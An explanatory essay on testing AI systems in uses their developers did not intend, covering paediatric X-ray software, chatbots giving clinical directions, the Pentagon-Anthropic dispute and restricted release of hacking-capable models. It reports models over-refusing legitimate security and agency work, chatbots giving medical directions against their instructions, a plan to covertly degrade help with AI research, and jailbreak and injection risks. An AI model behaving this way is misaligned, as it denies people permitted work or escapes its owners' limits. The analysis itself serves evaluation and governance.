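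Radiologists at a South Korean hospital tested a commercial AI program approved for adults on more than 2,000 X-rays of children (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*). The program flagged about 67% of the X-rays that paediatric radiologists considered abnormal, and wrongly flagged about 9% of the normal ones.

Its overall accuracy was about 87%, but this overstates how well it detected illness. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. At those rates, the program would catch 101 of them, miss 49 and raise 76 false alarms, so it would be right about 875 X-rays. A program that called every X-ray normal would be right about 850 without finding any sick children. For an owner concerned about missed illness, the 49 missed cases therefore matter more than the overall accuracy.

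Accuracy rose to about 97% when Shin and colleagues left out children aged two or younger and stopped counting enlarged hearts. This suggests conditions under which a hospital might use the program, which is more useful than a single verdict on whether it "works on children". The researchers probably chose these exclusions after seeing the results. If so, the 97% is probably a little too high, and a hospital should confirm it on new X-rays.

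Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a program for adults from the South Korean company Lunit, on children at another hospital. They used 958 consecutive X-rays of patients aged 2 to 14, so no one could choose the easy ones. A radiologist read them all for the study, and the researchers used the original reports, which specialists in children's radiology had approved, as a second opinion. Where the two readings differed, the researchers examined the X-ray again and agreed on an answer.

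This is a careful way to build a set of right answers from records that a hospital already has. It can't catch a mistake that both readers made, though, and the study included no babies, for whom adult software is most doubtful. The paper also lists Lunit as an affiliation, so a hospital should prefer to see an independent team repeat the result.

*Towards Accurate Point-of-Care Tests for Tuberculosis in Children*, a 2022 review, reports that the World Health Organization had recommended tuberculosis-detection software as an alternative to a human reader only for people aged 15 or over, and that few studies had included children. The review also shows that average performance is a poor guide to how the software will perform in a new clinic. The programs detected about 90% of tuberculosis cases fairly consistently, but they correctly cleared anywhere from 23% to 79% of people without the disease.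 At the lower end, a clinic would send more than three-quarters of its patients without tuberculosis for further tests.

Evidence on how diagnostic software performs in children is scarce. Ng (2023), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection and Diagnosis in Pediatric Radiology*, searched for studies of such software covering any part of a child's body and found 23 that met his criteria.

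### General chatbots as medical devices

A hospital chose the new use of the X-ray programs and could decide when to stop, but a language model's use can change in the middle of a conversation, even against its owner's instructions.

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device. Under the guidance in force in 2024, a program could generally avoid this regulation if it gave clinicians options and enough of the reasoning to judge them independently. A program that gave instructions in an emergency generally could not avoid it, because clinicians would have no time to check them.

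In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024; journal version 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter gave two popular language models a range of clinical scenarios and told them to stay within the FDA guidance. The FDA had not authorised either model as a device, but both readily gave the kind of advice that would require authorisation.

The study measured what kind of advice the models gave, not whether it was right. An answer could break the rules and still save a patient's life, so the study does not estimate harm. It shows that writing "do not give medical directions" in a model's instructions is weak evidence that the model won't give them. This is a problem for any rule that relies on the developer's stated purpose, such as the British rule on summarising tools. An owner can test directly whether a system stays within the limit,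 for example by counting how many of a meeting assistant's drafts contain advice that no doctor gave.

Disclaimers don't seem to stop users. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses general language models for clinical decisions, although the models come with statements that people should not. Researchers have begun to test some of these uses. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* tested general models on recordings of children's heartbeats and concludes that the evidence does not support routine use outside validated and supervised settings.

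### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, later received a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms permitted work that the public version's terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

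In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected mainly on principle to the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government may legally buy. His main objection to their use in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, was practical. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence but wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

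A test could in principle confirm or refute the claim about reliability, but Amodei gave no error rate and cited no test in his statement. In an earlier email quoted in the court order, he told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic's general knowledge of how Claude fails is relevant, but it is not a measurement of how Claude would perform in a particular weapon.

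The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the disputed uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The department objected to letting a supplier restrict lawful operations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Parnell argued that accepting all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical missions.

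Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, commanders had a legitimate worry about having to call a software company during a battle. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the broader point that, whatever Anthropic's leaders said, a supplier that can withhold an important technology or attach conditions to it can create an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

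On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The Defense Department used two laws to exclude the company, so the dispute went to two courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

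The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the exclusion. It was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain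 risk* (2026), she did not think that a contractor who is open about its restrictions poses the kind of risk the law covers.

The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government urged them on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely, given the court's record in similar cases. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

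Neither ruling settled whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon or who has to show that it is, though the facts in the district court's order indicate who could. Before each new Claude model goes into service, the department and its cloud suppliers test it on prompts that imitate real work, then compare the results with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and can't see the department's prompts. Anthropic knows most about how Claude fails, while the department knows the targets, the sensors and the rules its forces must follow.

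The department has to do the decisive test of any weapon, because nobody else can test the whole system in realistic conditions. Its directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, already called for such testing. But the department would need Anthropic, or any other supplier, to disclose known failures and help bring out the model's worst behaviour as well as its best. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" doesn't show that the model can do the job. A contractual ban is no substitute for a test either, though it is a reasonable precaution until somebody has run one.

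Even in peaceful work, a developer's permission didn't ensure that a system would perform well. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. A short trial on the agency's real questions would probably have revealed the problem before anyone depended on the model.

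### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five uses. The delay is the time from when people could first try a use to when the first substantial test of it became public.

| New use | Who tested it | Delay | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold on protein complexes | users, then the developer | days for informal trials, about three months for a large test | mostly the researchers who rely on it |
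| AlphaFold on mutations | independent biologists | about two months | mostly the researchers who rely on it |
| Adult X-ray software on children | hospital radiologists, once with the supplier | hard to date, but studies were still few in 2022 | the child |
| General chatbots as clinical advisers | independent researchers | nearly two years after ChatGPT's release | the patient |
| Claude in fully autonomous weapons | nobody in public | no test yet | soldiers and civilians |

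Success had little to do with how similar the new task sounded to the old one. Reading a child's X-ray sounds almost the same as reading an adult's, yet the program performed poorly on the youngest children. Predicting the structure of a protein complex and judging the effect of a mutation both sounded like natural extensions of AlphaFold's original task, predicting a protein's shape, but only the first worked well. A better guide is whether the new task depends on information the model already uses. Two proteins fit together according to much the same patterns as two parts of one protein, but predicting shapes had never required AlphaFold to detect when a single change made a shape unstable. This is easier to see after testing, however. The argument for using AlphaFold on mutations was a good one beforehand, so such reasoning is more useful for choosing which uses to test than as a reason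 to trust a system in a new use.

These cases don't show how often new uses succeed in general, because researchers are more likely to write up a surprising success or a popular idea that failed than a dull trial that somebody quickly abandoned.

Testing came quickest where somebody had already collected the right answers. A database already held the stability measurements Pak and colleagues needed, so they could post a first version of their study in September 2021, though a journal did not publish it until March 2023. Somebody also has to have a reason to run the test. Hospitals keep years of children's X-rays with specialists' reports, so a lack of answers doesn't explain why there were so few studies of children. Weissman and colleagues needed little more than clinical scenarios and access to two chatbots, but their test still came after millions of people had started asking chatbots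 about their health.

The biologists had an obvious reason to test the system, because a bad prediction would waste months of their own laboratory work. A radiologist who trusts an X-ray program or a company that sells a chatbot may be sued over a missed illness, but doesn't suffer the illness. Decision-makers are furthest from the harm with autonomous weapons, since the people in the line of fire have no part in choosing the model or the test. However, the Pentagon decides when a weapon enters service, so it can insist on seeing the test results first. Chatbot owners have less control, because their users start new uses without asking anyone.

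## Deciding what to do about a use that testing has turned up

Once somebody has tested a system in a new use, the developer or owner has to decide whether to allow that use. The table lists six possible responses, from lightest to heaviest. A developer can combine several of them.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost to legitimate users | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
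| Support the use | The system meets a pass mark, set beforehand, in the real setting | Little, though the work delays other features | Repeat the test on each new version |
| Document its limits | The system works in some conditions, and users can tell which they are in | The warning puts off some people who would have coped | Ask users what the limits are and watch whether they keep to them |
| Forbid it in the terms | The use does harm, but the system can't tell it from permitted work | Honest users stop and others carry on | Count the violations found and what happened to each |
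| Block it technically | A filter can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones | The filter refuses some legitimate work | Measure both kinds of mistake |
| Open it to vetted users only | The same ability is very useful to some people and very dangerous in the hands of others | Delay, paperwork and exclusion | Apply under a false identity, and time honest applications |
| Withhold the system | Severe harm remains likely despite the other measures | Everyone loses every use | Check for equivalent systems elsewhere, and for risks inside the company |

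### Supporting a use or describing its limits

If the meeting assistant's live captions prove fast and accurate enough for a deaf employee, the developer can advertise them. The developer then has to keep them working, because an update that improves the written summaries might slow the captions down.

For Welsh meetings, the developer might write: "In our test, a quarter of the words were wrong. Check every summary against the recording." That is more useful than "English only" because the Cardiff office can decide whether checking is worth its time.

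A warning works best when the person who reads it can also catch the error. A manager may see a warning about unchecked summaries, but an employee whose disciplinary file contains such a summary does not. Tesla's advice against using Autopilot on slippery roads didn't stop drivers from doing so. Before relying on a warning, a developer should check what people do after reading it.

### What the terms of use can and can't do

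Developers often respond to a harmful use by forbidding it. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had sued for damages or a court order to stop the misuse, despite obvious opportunities. For example, the licences of openly available image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost universally forbid making intimate pictures of people without their consent, but many people make them anyway. San Francisco's City Attorney, rather than a model developer, sued the owners of websites that misused such models.

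Henderson and Lemley think developers would have trouble enforcing their licences and contracts under American law. A licence usually depends on copyright, and developers probably have no copyright in their models' output and may have none in the weights. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a stranger who copies output that a user posted online has not broken one. Courts had not yet tested this analysis, so it shows that enforcement is uncertain rather than impossible.

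Terms of use can also deter good-faith research into a model's dangers. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to prohibit, though they concede that this leaves developers with fewer tools of their own.

Developers have recently relied less on contracts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers risky. These refusals can stop a user without a lawsuit, but only if the developer runs the model and can see how people use it, which Anthropic couldn't do at the Pentagon.

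A developer may exclude a use in writing because the system failed a test, because nobody tested that use, or because a lawyer wanted to limit the company's liability, so the exclusion alone doesn't show how well the system would perform. An owner has reason to avoid a use if the system failed a test of it, but the system might do well at a use nobody has tested. None of these reasons shows whether people already use the system that way.

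Many exclusions aren't specific to the model. When Gao and colleagues compared the ethics passages in documents for open models, they found that many projects had the same text word for word, especially in model cards. Some of the repetition may be harmless, since a developer can publish one model in several sizes, but copied text doesn't show that anyone examined the model it now describes. Developers should therefore give the reason for each exclusion and, if there was a test, the date, version and result.

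### Counting a block's mistakes

A technical block can let harmful requests through or stop legitimate ones, and developers usually publish more about the first problem. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI also uses classifiers and account checks, so the real figure should be lower. It does not report in the same announcement how often Astra refuses legitimate requests.

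Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured the second kind of mistake. His team at the AI company Scale analysed 2,390 real requests to language models from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (making it more difficult to attack) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, but they refused no requests about reading logs.

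According to *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the paper on the same study, models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They also refused more often when students said they had permission. The students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous, which would partly explain the higher refusal rate. A model is right not to take such a claim at face value, since an attacker can type the same sentence. But if claiming permission makes a refusal more likely, honest users are less likely to get help when they explain that they have it.

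A developer can weigh the harm of letting a misuse through against the harm of blocking legitimate uses. Suppose 30 employers a year use the meeting assistant to search for union organisers, and a filter would stop 27 of them. On the points scale used earlier to rank off-purpose uses, each search has an expected harm of 50 points, so the filter would prevent 1,350 points of harm a year. Suppose customers also make 50,000 legitimate searches a year for what one person has said, and each wrongly blocked search does 1 point of harm. The filter is worth having only if it blocks fewer than 2.7% of the legitimate searches (1,350 / 50,000).

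The most direct way to measure how much a block hinders legitimate work is to run the same model with and without it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports this comparison for one benchmark of scientific work. The public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%, and the version for vetted users scored 75.3%. The average difference of 0.7 points is small, but the block could still stop all the work of a few biologists.

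Users and testers also need to know when a block has taken effect. Anthropic originally planned for its Fable and Mythos models to give less effective help with some AI research without telling the user. After protests, it apologised and said it would make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). If a limit is hidden, the model will score low when tested, and an evaluator could easily conclude that it is incapable.

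### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model to its launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two main reasons for limiting access. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair them before attackers had similar models. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model first.

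In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, such as power companies and healthcare providers. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it gives low priority to a small hospital's software supplier.

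European governments were also near the back of the line for access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only Germany's was known to be in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AISI had already tested it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were making these decisions. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos* reports that the president of Germany's central bank asked for all institutions to have access so that competition would be fair.

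Anthropic then lost control of the decision when the US government placed export controls on both Mythos and Fable 5, a newly released public model with safeguards against hacking. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* attributes the controls at least partly to a report that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Cisco and some other early testers kept the preview version while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. ENISA was testing it by September, after what BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as five months of negotiations.

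In October, Anthropic opened a wider verification programme with three levels of access, and any security team can apply. It now sells the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted some of Astra's functions instead of the whole model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company planned to release Astra soon but to offer its most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers at first, and then to members of Daybreak Blue, one tier of its programme for defenders.

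OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Without the names, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI chose suitable testers. Paying ChatGPT customers complained that the general release was slower than they expected. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

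OpenAI later trained a version of Astra to find and exploit flaws. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI first released it to selected members of a stricter tier, Daybreak Red. By default, requests must come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the customer has permission for the model's actions.

If a developer withholds a whole model, as Anthropic did at first, people who wanted it for chemistry or accounting can't use it. Withholding only some functions lets them use it, but safety then depends on the filter that blocks those functions. Anthropic has since moved towards this second approach, which is OpenAI's, by releasing the Fable models.

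### Complaints from defenders

Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Anthropic's Fable refused anything remotely connected with hacking, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). During a two-day attack on the coding platform OpenCode, AI models helped its staff investigate but refused once the staff uploaded code that might be malicious. The staff had to get special access from OpenAI to continue, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays an Axios report.

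Verifying users also causes problems. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer who wanted Claude to repair his own product objects to waiting several days, handing over an identity document and letting Anthropic keep his data. Anthropic has partly addressed the objection about data by letting eligible customers with an existing no-retention agreement keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Others in the industry say that a model may answer a verified user one day and refuse the same request the next. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) quotes Chris Thompson of the security company RemoteThreat as saying that such restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models.

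People who had no trouble are less likely to complain, so these accounts don't show how common refusals are. Campbell's figures suggest the problem is real, although students in a competition may phrase their requests differently from professionals.

Criminals can use open models without safeguards, as the critics also argue, but these models still trail closed ones at hacking, so restricting a closed model gives defenders a few months' head start. The best measure of success is how many serious flaws defenders repair in that time. Counting the flaws a model finds, or those its developer reports to the software's maintainers, isn't enough, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install the repair.

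Developers could reduce the harm caused by exclusion by verifying people before an emergency, since a company under attack can't wait several days for approval. They could also publish how long decisions take and allow appeals.

Withholding a system from everyone makes sense only if vetting and blocking both leave too much risk. Even a withheld system may still be dangerous inside the company. OpenAI points out that a model with Astra's abilities could cause harm without a malicious user by taking unauthorised actions, including during development. It therefore delayed some training as well as parts of the release while it strengthened its controls.

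### Who should test what

Developers, owners and outside evaluators each lack something they need. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that outside auditors may not get the information they need, while internal ones may have a conflict of interest. Their method starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, and the chart includes the people the system affects. They tried the method on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing help, with encouraging early results. The simpler division of responsibilities below is based on who has access to the system, who knows the setting and who can act on the result.

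| Work | Who should lead | Why | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous abilities | the developer, with an outside evaluator repeating the main tests | The developer can remove safeguards and train the model further | the developer, or a regulator |
| Testing a new use in its setting | the owner | The owner has the users, the equipment and the cases | the owner |
| Checking exclusions, blocks and vetting | an outside evaluator | The evaluator earns nothing from the product's sales | the developer |
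| Watching for new uses | the developer and the owner | Each sees only part of what people do | both |

A doctors' surgery that wants to use the meeting assistant in consultations should test the assistant's notes itself. It can't retrain the speech model to see what else the model might reveal about patients, so the developer should do that and give the surgery the results. This division is based on who is best placed to do the work, and the legal duty may fall on someone else.

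An outside evaluator can usually only report a problem. The developer should therefore agree beforehand which findings would delay a release or restrict a use, and let the evaluator publish at least its conclusion. If an owner, such as an employer or an army, could seriously harm people who have no say, an outsider should also check the owner's test.

### Publishing a dangerous finding

Publishing a test of a harmful use lets others check it and prepare defences, but it can also teach people how to do the harm. Anthropic faced this problem with the flaws Mythos Preview had found. It described some that developers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the code, and there is no practical way to work out the document from the code. When Anthropic releases the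 details after a repair, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it had written the same text in April.

A hash doesn't prove that the flaw was serious. A company could also publish hashes of 100 claims and later reveal only the 20 that turned out well, so it should commit to revealing all of them by a set date.

This method suits software because the secret becomes harmless once the flaw is repaired, but nobody can issue a repair for a method of making a pathogen. An evaluator can then publish the ability tested, the score, the comparison with other tools and the effort put into elicitation. The prompts and full records can go only to a few people able to repeat the work, though everyone else then has to trust those people. Independent checks of OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Cyber, for instance, remain limited.

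Keeping test questions private also helps keep the answers out of a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it had to build a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

Keeping most off-purpose uses secret does more harm than good. Any manager can think of ranking staff by how much they speak in meetings, so managers would learn little from a report that the assistant makes this easy, but employees would gain a reason to object. It helps to ask whether publication would be more useful to the people who might do the harm or to those who could prevent it.

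### When to test again

A decision about a use applies to the system and users that somebody tested. Four kinds of change should reopen it:

- **New tools.** If the meeting assistant gains access to email, the developer should repeat its tests of misuse with email connected, including any in which a meeting guest tries to make it send out a transcript.
- **Further training.** Training can add an ability or weaken a refusal. A developer that adapts a model for one purpose, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, should repeat the tests for dangerous abilities and for actions outside the permitted task.
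- **New users.** Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview were large organisations with security teams. Evidence that they used it safely is weak support for opening it to thousands of smaller applicants, so each expansion needs a new check of the vetting and monitoring.
- **An observed new use.** If records show that clinics have started using the assistant in consultations, the developer should find out how often and what the notes are for, then choose a response again.

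Somebody has to be responsible for noticing these changes. The owner knows when it connects a new tool but may not know when the developer retrains the model, so their contract should require each to tell the other. The yearly review of the list of uses can catch changes that neither reported.

A new evaluation can also justify a lighter response. If the next speech model makes few mistakes in Welsh, the developer should remove the warning and support the use, so that the Cardiff office doesn't keep checking every summary against the recording unnecessarily.
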